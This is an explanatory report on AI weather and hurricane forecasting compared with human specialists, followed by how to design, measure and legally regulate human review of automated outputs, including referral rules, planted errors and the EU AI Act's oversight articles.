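Officials stressed that the April advisory was not a prediction. Reassurance carries risks too, as the trial over what experts told residents of L'Aquila before Italy's 2009 earthquake showed. The uneventful December advisory is very weak evidence against the 1% estimate. If each advisory carries a 1% chance of a megaquake, JMA could issue 69 of them and still have an even chance of seeing none. People may have stopped checking their emergency bags long before then, so the advisories' usefulness depends largely on whether officials can persuade people to prepare for a megaquake without making it sound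 likely.

### How an AI weather model works

Weather forecasters issue forecasts every day and soon see what happened, so they can check their work far more often than seismologists who study megaquakes. These frequent outcomes also give machine-learning models plenty of examples to learn from.

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. It advances in small time steps and needs a supercomputer. An AI weather model also starts from the current state, but it has learned from decades of past weather how one state tends to lead to the next. It typically predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then starts from that prediction to predict the next six. Training takes a great deal of computing, but each forecast then takes minutes or less.

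The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally in early 2025, alongside its physics-based model. Forecasters now use both. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* (2025), AI models forecast temperature, wind and rainfall up to seven days ahead as well as traditional models do, and sometimes better. Physics-based models remain more reliable for local detail, such as rain in a small valley. AIFS may use about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

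Forecasts that take little compute make large ensembles practical. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which shows how much small uncertainties matter. If a hurricane crosses a county in 300 of 1,000 forecasts, the forecaster can put the chance of a crossing at roughly 30%.

AI guidance is only partly independent of physics-based models, which limits its value as a second opinion. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), calls it independent, with different types of error. But most AI models are trained on reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model, and both kinds of model start from many of the same observations. If no aircraft or satellite has measured a storm well, both may place it wrongly.

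### From several models to one hurricane forecast

The NHC issues a forecast for each tropical storm every six hours, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead. Forecasters have three hours to prepare it. For the cycle that begins at 12:00 UTC, they must publish at 15:00, but the main American physics-based model, the GFS, doesn't finish its new run until about 16:00, so they adjust the 06:00 run instead. If that run put the storm 20 miles west of its actual position at 12:00, software shifts the forecast so that it starts in the right place.

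Other programs combine the models. Suppose three models place a hurricane 40 miles west, 10 miles east and 60 miles east of a city three days from now. A simple average places it 10 miles east. A corrected consensus also adjusts for past errors. If the first model has lately placed storms 30 miles too far west, the correction moves its forecast to 10 miles west of the city and the average to 20 miles east. The NHC's corrected consensus, HCCA, works roughly this way but also gives more weight to models that have done well.

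A hurricane specialist then decides how closely to follow the consensus. Dan Brown of the NHC told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). The specialist judges which models are forecasting the storm best and decides how much to change the previous forecast. The NHC issues a hurricane warning about 36 hours before it expects winds of tropical-storm strength, and local authorities decide whom to evacuate.

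Keeping the official track steady sacrifices some accuracy. Suppose a specialist moves the track halfway towards each new model forecast. If the model shifts 80 miles east and stays there, the official track is still 40 miles behind after one cycle and 20 after two. But if the model shifts back six hours later, the specialist has moved the track by only 40 miles, which may have spared a county an unnecessary evacuation.

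Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Kauaʻi in September 2026, illustrates both effects. Google DeepMind's model had the smallest overall track error of any model, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved east more steadily. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast also settled on the right track sooner, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A program could also move a forecast halfway towards each new run, so a fairer test would compare the specialists with a smoothed version of DeepMind's model.

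### What hurricane forecasters add

Before AI models arrived, forecasters clearly improved on individual models but had more trouble beating the best combination of them. In a long comparison published by David Novak and colleagues in 2014, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center did 20–40% better than the two main American models on heavy rain a day ahead, and 5–15% better than the European one. They did not beat the best statistically corrected ensemble. When they changed a temperature forecast by at least 8°F, they usually improved it a lot. Those forecasters, at least, seem to have had good reasons for their biggest departures from the guidance, unlike the experts in the earlier studies who saw too many exceptions.

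Hurricane forecasts show a similar pattern. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the NHC's official forecasts with the models its forecasters could use. From 2023 to 2025, official track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as accurate as the best consensus programs, which combine models, so forecasters added little accuracy on average. They did add steadiness at four and five days ahead, where the official forecasts had low errors and changed notably little from one cycle to the next.

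In 2025 the specialists did better than the consensus programs in the Atlantic, but DeepMind's model did slightly better than the specialists on forecasts up to three days ahead. Its lead has since grown.

| Period and region | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Official forecast beat the consensus programs; DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Larger official errors than usual, but better prediction of rapid strengthening than the models |
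| 2025, eastern Pacific | Official forecast beat nearly all models; DeepMind excelled from 48 to 120 hours | Official forecast about equal to the best consensus programs |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and both Pacific regions | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | DeepMind about equal to the official forecast; HCCA best |

In 2025, the average error of official five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles. A 30% improvement would reduce that by about 49 nautical miles, enough to change which counties are at risk. Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model is therefore wrong for track, even by the NHC's own figures.

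Specialists had reasons not to copy DeepMind's track every time. They had to choose before they knew which model would do best, and they deliberately gave up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady. In 2025 they also had little experience with the model, which was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms. But DeepMind has now led for two seasons, so luck is a less likely explanation for its lead. Specialists see the model's output, so it already influences the official forecast. When their forecast is less accurate than the model's, they have lost accuracy by giving weight to something else.

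The two sets of results are becoming harder to separate. In 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus programs, so a specialist who compares the model with one of those programs may partly be comparing the model with itself. Seasons also differ in difficulty. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025), official track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, before the NHC used the new AI models in operations.

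The case for specialists is strongest in forecasting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 35 miles per hour in a day. Forecasters measure success with the critical success index, which divides correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. If ten storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts six of them, plus two that don't, the index is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. Forecasters can't raise the index just by predicting rapid intensification every time, because false alarms lower it. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the model guidance and also detected more cases. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official forecasts also had an advantage in the Atlantic.

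AI sometimes contributes to that success. About three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that it would strengthen rapidly, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). The NHC forecast Category 5 from the time Melissa became a hurricane, which it had never done before. NOAA reports that the NHC's track forecast four days before landfall was 11 nautical miles off. DeepMind's track was about as good or slightly better. The specialists deserve credit for trusting a new model in time, but one storm can't show how often they choose the right model to trust.

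The same caution applies to Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida near Destin in October 2026. Conventional models at first pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told NPR that such successes leave forecasters "a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why an answer is right (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Hurricane forecasters can at least gather more evidence quickly, because each storm adds dozens of forecasts to the model's record.

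### Record-breaking weather

An AI model's track record is least useful for judging its forecasts of weather more extreme than anything in its training data. The way developers train these models can also make them underestimate extremes.

Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of four valleys, each equally likely. A model that forecasts all the rain in one valley will usually pick the wrong one, which creates two errors, one in the valley it picked and one in the valley where the rain fell. Its squared errors add up to 2,400 on average. A model that forecasts 10 millimetres in every valley totals only 1,200, although no valley will get 10 millimetres. If people evacuate at 30 millimetres, this better-scoring forecast would never trigger an evacuation. An ensemble can avoid this by putting 40 millimetres in a different valley in each run, so that forecasters see a 25% chance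 of a flood in each valley.

Averaging can also understate wind speed, because models usually forecast the wind's east-west and north-south parts separately. If a wind of 20 metres per second is equally likely to come from the south-west or the north-west, averaging each part gives a wind of only 14 metres per second from the west.

In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record broke the previous one by a wider margin. One would expect this because AI models learn from past weather, while physics-based models use equations that still apply in unprecedented conditions. But Zhang and colleagues mostly tested single forecasts rather than ensembles,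 and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used, such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

Newer results from hurricanes are mixed. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than the centre's physics-based model but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season, but it applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble that forecasters rely on. DeepMind's success with Melissa shows that learned models can forecast violent storms well. But Melissa was one of several Category 5 hurricanes in recent decades, so that success may not carry over to record-breaking events, which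 have no equal in the data.

Forecasters can help here by giving the physics-based model more weight when the weather approaches a record. They need to recognise the situation in advance, and the measurements of rapid intensification are only indirect evidence that they can. Forecasters who have never seen such weather may also distrust a correct forecast of it.

### Who should issue the warning?

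As AI makes good forecasts cheap to produce, many organisations besides national weather services could issue warnings. In October 2025 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, held an extraordinary Congress of its member countries to consider how to use AI. Members agreed to build AI into the shared global forecasting system to complement existing methods rather than replace them. They also approved technical regulations meant to ensure that national laws support the "authoritative and trusted role" of national services in issuing warnings, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025).

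WMO warns in *Artificial intelligence* that AI models may do less well in rare events and in places with few observations, and that some of their outputs are hard to explain or physically inconsistent. It also argues that life-saving warnings need accountability and public trust as well as speed. A national service has to answer to its government and knows which local groups are vulnerable, while a technology company may have no office in the country.

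*Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025), a WMO article by officials who work on weather services, expects people to remain involved mainly where lives and property are at stake, while some routine forecasts might become fully automatic. It also describes tools in which one AI model reads radar and satellite images, a language model drafts the weather bulletin, and another component looks up official procedures. With such tools, a forecaster might spend less time writing a warning and more time deciding whether to send it.

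National services also have a stake in this position. They make up WMO's membership, and a legal role as the authoritative source helps them defend their budgets against cheaper private forecasts. Jean and colleagues note that the services compete with large technology companies for staff who can build AI models. The same Congress asked for a task force to revise WMO's plans because of "ongoing liquidity challenges", and WMO's Executive Council confirmed a budget of 138.7 million Swiss francs for 2026 and 2027.

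Private AI models were trained on data that public services spent decades collecting, and they need new observations every day to start each forecast. A government that closed its weather stations because AI forecasts are cheap would soon make those forecasts worse. Poorer countries can also gain from running AI themselves. In Malawi, forecasters use Bris, a Norwegian AI model, in a package of tools that runs locally, and compare its forecasts with their existing ones. This way, the people who will issue the warnings can build their own record of the model's errors.

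The case for a single authoritative source of warnings is separate from the case for human forecasters. In Sichuan, software produced all the earthquake alerts, and the dispute was over who could issue them. A national service could publish DeepMind's track forecast unchanged and still be the only body entitled to warn the public. Whether its specialists should keep adjusting the track depends on results such as those from 2025 and 2026. So far, these support the specialists' work on rapid intensification more strongly than their changes to the track.

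## How can human review be designed so that it works?

Hurricane specialists have improved forecasts of rapid intensification more clearly than forecasts of a storm's track, so a forecasting office would probably gain most by having them concentrate on storms that may strengthen quickly. Any organisation with more model outputs than its reviewers can check also has to choose which ones they see. It has to give reviewers evidence to check those outputs against, and obtain a judgement that doesn't simply repeat the model's. It then has to act on that judgement and find out whether it was right.

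### Which outputs should a person see?

The basic referral rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine can either classify an item or reject it as too uncertain. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best balance between errors and rejections, which is to reject an item when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If rejected items go to a person, the loss from rejecting includes that person's time and mistakes.

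Let p be the chance that the machine's output is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer would get the same case wrong, L the harm an error does, and R the cost of the reviewer's time. Referring a case to the reviewer is worthwhile when p × L is greater than R + q × L. If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer gets 10% of such cases wrong, the organisation should refer any output with more than a 12% chance of being wrong. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be 2%. In this example, most of the cost of review comes from the reviewer's mistakes. The organisation also has to measure q on the cases it refers, which are usually harder than average.

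Many organisations can't put a price on a review, but they know how many cases their staff can handle. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that the best rule for them has the same form as when the price is known. The organisation ranks outputs by the expected harm from error and refers the highest-ranked ones first, until its reviewers are fully occupied.

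Suppose a system produces 500 outputs a day and has enough reviewers to check 50 of them. Suppose also that all errors are equally harmful and that the reviewers get 10% of the doubtful cases wrong.

| Model's confidence | Outputs | Chance of error | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 30% | 15 | 5 |
| Medium | 150 | 6% | 9 | 9 |
| High | 300 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
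| Total | 500 | | 27 | 17 |

Reviewing the 50 doubtful outputs removes ten errors a day. Reviewing 50 outputs picked at random would remove fewer than three, even if the reviewer caught every error.

The benefit shrinks if output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L here is the time each review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If the system in the example doubled its output to 1,000 a day and reviewers kept checking 50, they would still remove ten errors, but 44 would remain instead of 17. A manager who looked only at the number of errors caught would miss this increase.

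The outputs most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth reviewing. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of error, whether a reviewer can still do anything about it, how much harm it would do, and the resources the review requires. For example, a doubtful alert about a train can wait if the train has already passed the damaged track. In the paper's test, with capacity to review 20% of outputs, the paper's ranking caught only slightly more wrong answers than ranking by the chance of error alone, but it left less exposure to error after review. This reduction in exposure depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

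Referred cases also have to wait for a reviewer. If a check takes nine minutes, one person can do 50 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, but should be sent fewer because waits grow sharply as the reviewer gets busier. The simplest queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of 36 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and nearly three hours at 95%. *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that spending extra time on one case lengthens the wait for the others. A good referral rule therefore refers fewer cases when the queue is long. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) does this by adjusting the penalty for referral to the state of the queue.

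### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a software update to the sensors makes 40 of the 300 high-confidence outputs wrong, while the model still gives each a 1% chance of error. The referral rule selects the same 50 doubtful cases, so the reviewers see none of the 40. Errors after review rise from 17 to 54, but the reviewers' log shows no change.

Researchers have found this kind of failure in real models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images and measured how much accuracy improved when the least confident 10% of outputs were set aside. As the images became less like the training data, the improvement fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting those outputs aside lowered accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that models became confidently wrong when the data differed from their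 training data. Its tests included cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data.

Better calibration may not solve the problem. When an organisation can review only 50 cases, the choice of cases depends on how the model ranks them. An adjustment that lowers all the model's confidence scores can leave that ranking largely unchanged. In the same 2025 paper, a standard adjustment of this kind improved calibration on a set of small photographs but didn't help the model choose which cases to set aside. Combining several separately trained networks did improve the ranking.

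Disagreement between models is a useful second reason to refer a forecast to a human reviewer. If one model gives a river a 5% chance of flooding a road and another gives it 60%, at least one is badly wrong, even if both report high confidence. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistake, so comparing a learned model with a physics-based one is more useful than comparing two models of the same design.

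A third trigger is an input unlike anything in the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Heng and Soh combined a model's scores with a measure of distance from its training data, which made the choice of cases more robust when inputs differed from that data. In the paper's own experiments, the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received only a third of a video's frames, which suggests that confidence alone is a poor guide to missing evidence. A hand-written rule can help, for example by sending a reviewer any forecast made while an important sensor is offline.

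None of these triggers would reliably catch a change in what familiar inputs mean. If engineers alter a dam upstream, the same rainfall may produce a different flood, even though the readings look normal and all the models' forecasts agree. People can notice this only by comparing some high-confidence outputs with what happened. In the 500-output example, reviewers could use ten of their 50 daily checks on a random sample of the 300 high-confidence outputs. If they recognised the errors they saw, they would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one of the 40 new errors on the first day. They would also miss about two more errors a day among the doubtful cases they no longer had time to check.

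Small changes are much harder to find. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested monitoring with up to 2,000 checks, which detected a 2.5% change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only 11.3% of the time. At ten checks a day, 2,000 checks would take more than six months.

### Evidence the reviewer can check

A reviewer who sees only the model's answer and its confidence has little basis for disagreeing with either. The officers who exposed the false alarm of November 1979 could check it against radar, and a tsunami analyst can check a forecast against a tide gauge. The evidence also has to be quick to use. Explanations often make people accept wrong advice, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A tide-gauge reading beside the forecast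 wave height would probably make checking that easy, but a page of text about the model's reasoning might not.

A second reviewer can also provide independent evidence. The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle": one person may check another's decision afterwards, or both may judge the case separately without knowing each other's answer. Separate judgements make one person's mistake less likely to influence the other, but they lose much of this benefit if both people see the model's output before deciding.

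### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they accept advice on it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the approach to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI. In it, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, tried to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, and some of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

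When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Showing the confidence figure made no significant difference.

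Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, people with forcing found the right ingredient 57% of the time and people without it 56%. Forcing helped people catch more of the wrong advice, so it must have made their answers worse when the advice was correct, probably because they overrode more of it. Forcing would suit a job in which following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

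Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Forcing also failed in the heart-sound trial, and *Who Does What?* cites work in which it made automation bias worse. An organisation should therefore test forcing on its own reviewers before relying on it. Recording a reviewer's first answer is still useful where time allows, because it shows how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

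### Hiding doubtful outputs

Another remedy is to hide the outputs most likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur together. After three cases without AI, one group saw all of a model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful ones. The table covers the diagnoses on which the model was wrong or the researchers withheld its prediction.

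| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the conditions they covered. If duty scientists reacted the same way to a tsunami model that withheld its doubtful forecasts, they would miss more tsunamis, which is a worse error than a false alarm.

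A real system would probably do less well than this one, because the researchers used the right diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, whereas a working referral rule can only estimate which predictions are wrong. Experience may help, since missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects. A safer design might hide all of the model's predictions for a case until the reviewer has answered. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong advice.

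### Planted errors and training on failures

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, so some employers add artificial ones. In airport screening, software for Threat Image Projection can insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag at unpredictable times, then tell the screener at once whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends this approach for other kinds of oversight. Laboratory evidence supports the idea. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

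Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They must also never take effect. A warning center could plant them safely in a copy of its system or in a review of past events, but a false tsunami warning in the live queue would be dangerous if the software meant to remove it failed.

Training can also show people how the system fails. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. They still didn't check everything, and the training didn't reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. For a warning center, the most useful training cases are probably its own past errors, such as a distant earthquake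 that the software misclassified as local.

### What reviewers need besides a good screen

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that effective oversight has four requirements. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise them, the person overseeing the system must understand it, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, and have intentions that fit the task. Employers strongly influence all four.

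Reviewers need enough time for each question. In an EDPS example, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, but deciding whether it shows an offence takes longer. A single time target for both would leave reviewers too little time for the harder cases.

Workload also affects how people review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, in effect making up their own referral rule.

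Reviewers who have the authority to stop a system may still accept an output they doubt, because they expect trouble if they override it and it turns out to have been right. Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the ways human review fails. Employers can reduce the need for courage by promising not to punish overrides that were reasonable at the time. Employers also influence what reviewers try to achieve. According to EDPS, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions and found that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

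People who may have to take over also need practice without the system. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had relied on automation they didn't fully understand, and they could not fly the aircraft properly once the automation disconnected. A seismic network could have its duty scientists work through recordings of past large earthquakes by hand.

Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. In the model of oversight that Chiodo and colleagues use, an emergency stop halts the machine without any output. That is safe for a factory robot, but for a warning system, no output means no warning. Suppose ten alerts a year get no answer in time and three of them are real. If the system holds unanswered alerts, it misses three events, and if it sends them, it causes seven false alarms. Sending is the better default when a miss is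 more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it is for tsunamis. An automatic action that is dangerous in itself, such as moving patients out of intensive care, should usually wait for a person.

### Learning from the result

Reviewers can improve only if they find out how their cases turned out. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) describes a three-month study in which reviewers did not find out. Eight university tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

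The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery in questionnaires. But the tutors were still unsure whether their reviews mattered, because apart from that one revision their comments did not change the assistant.

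The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. An interface can make review more pleasant without making it more accurate, and a filter that lets people choose interesting conversations may lead them to skip dull ones that contain mistakes. The tutors also had the new features for only about three weeks.

The tutors' comments also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can supply a standard for how much help to give, and that whoever runs the system has to set it. Until they do, nobody can say what share of errors reviewers catch.

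If reviewers see only low-confidence outputs, the organisation learns little about errors in the high-confidence ones, and retraining the model on the reviewers' corrections will do little to fix those errors. Randomly checking high-confidence outputs helps with retraining as well as with detecting change.

### Setting limits instead of approving cases

A system should not require a person to approve each case when there is no time to examine it, when the reviewer has no evidence beyond the model's output, or when most past overrides were wrong. ShakeAlert's operators choose its alert thresholds in advance because checking each alert would use up the warning time. Under these conditions, people contribute more by setting limits beforehand and auditing results afterwards.

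Besides the alert threshold, people can specify when the software may act alone, the largest area it may alert without a second source of data, and what it should do when too few sensors are working. EDPS recommends that systems halt or change their behaviour in conditions they can't handle, and tell their users when this happens. Staff have to confirm after every update that these limits still work. Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning came after one safeguard was lost in an update and another was incompletely installed.

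Audits usually rely on samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of outputs, auditors need to check about 300 outputs. But if 5% of the outputs concern small islands, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them, so auditors could easily miss a fault confined to the islands. Auditors should sample such groups separately and check more of the cases where an error would do most harm. An audit also comes too late for anyone an error has already hurt, so it can't replace prior approval when the harm would be irreversible and there is time for a proper check.

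### Measuring whether review works

How often reviewers agree with the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it reveals little about whether they help. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Two reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, could both agree with the system 95% of the time and leave very different numbers of errors. If the first overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs, no errors remain. If the second overrides 50 at random, they would correct two or three errors but make about 47 correct outputs wrong, leaving about 95 errors in total.

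A manager can tell these two apart by planting errors. With two planted a day, each reviewer will have faced 100 after ten working weeks. The measured catch rate of someone who catches half of them on average will then probably fall between about 40% and 60%, a much narrower range than the few real errors of a good model would allow. The manager should also compare the planted errors with real ones that come to light later, in case the planted ones were easier to spot.

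Reviewers can catch most of the AI's errors and still wrongly override too many correct outputs, so the organisation has to follow up overridden outputs as well. This is straightforward for a flood forecast but harder when an override changes the outcome. If a doctor rejects an alert and doesn't treat the patient, later tests may show whether the alert was right, but treatment may stop the illness before it develops far enough to confirm the alert.

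The time reviewers spend on each case is most useful as a warning sign. If they approve difficult outputs in three seconds, they can't be checking them, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may be slow rather than careful. Comparing the time spent on planted errors with the time spent on routine cases is more informative. If reviewers spend the same time on both and miss most of the planted errors, they probably aren't noticing anything unusual.

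The most direct test compares outcomes with and without review. Where a mistake would do little harm, an organisation can let a random half of the referred outputs take effect unreviewed. If review cuts errors from 30% to 10%, as it did for the doubtful outputs in the 500-output example, 100 cases in each group will usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4% would take about 1,900 in each group. Where skipping review would be too dangerous, the organisation can store each output before the reviewer sees it, then score both the original and the reviewed version against what happened. The National Hurricane Center's verification reports make a similar comparison between official forecasts and model forecasts. A tsunami center will have too few destructive waves for either comparison, so it must rely on planted errors and replays of past earthquakes.

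## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong decision?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't set the share of errors a reviewer must catch. Planting errors to measure how many reviewers catch goes beyond what European law explicitly requires. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

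### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the oversight rule with amendments up to July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under the third, the provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

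The fourth paragraph lists what the reviewer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

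Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each output beforehand, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. The provider of a warning system would have to decide whether the system's safe state is to stop sending alerts or to switch to a simpler backup that keeps sending them.

Under the clause on automation bias, the provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of the tendency but doesn't have to prove that they resist it. A line in the manual might satisfy the clause, although the process-plant experiment suggests that seeing a system fail works better than being told that it can.

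What the law requires in practice will depend largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A system could pass a checklist because its screen has an override button and its manual mentions automation bias, while an experiment might show that reviewers using both catch only one error in five.

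Official European standards may settle the question, because the Act presumes that a system that follows them complies. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. It describes the rest as under development.

Only the fifth paragraph requires approval beforehand, and only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason, and allows the system's operator to be one of the two. Both people see the proposed match first, so the second check is only partly independent. EU or national law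 can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

### What the user organisation must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them.

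Some managers in the Polish employment service forbade overrides, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give reviewers authority. The law is less clear about workload. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources and doesn't limit how many cases one person may review in a day. The "support" it requires could include enough time for each case, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

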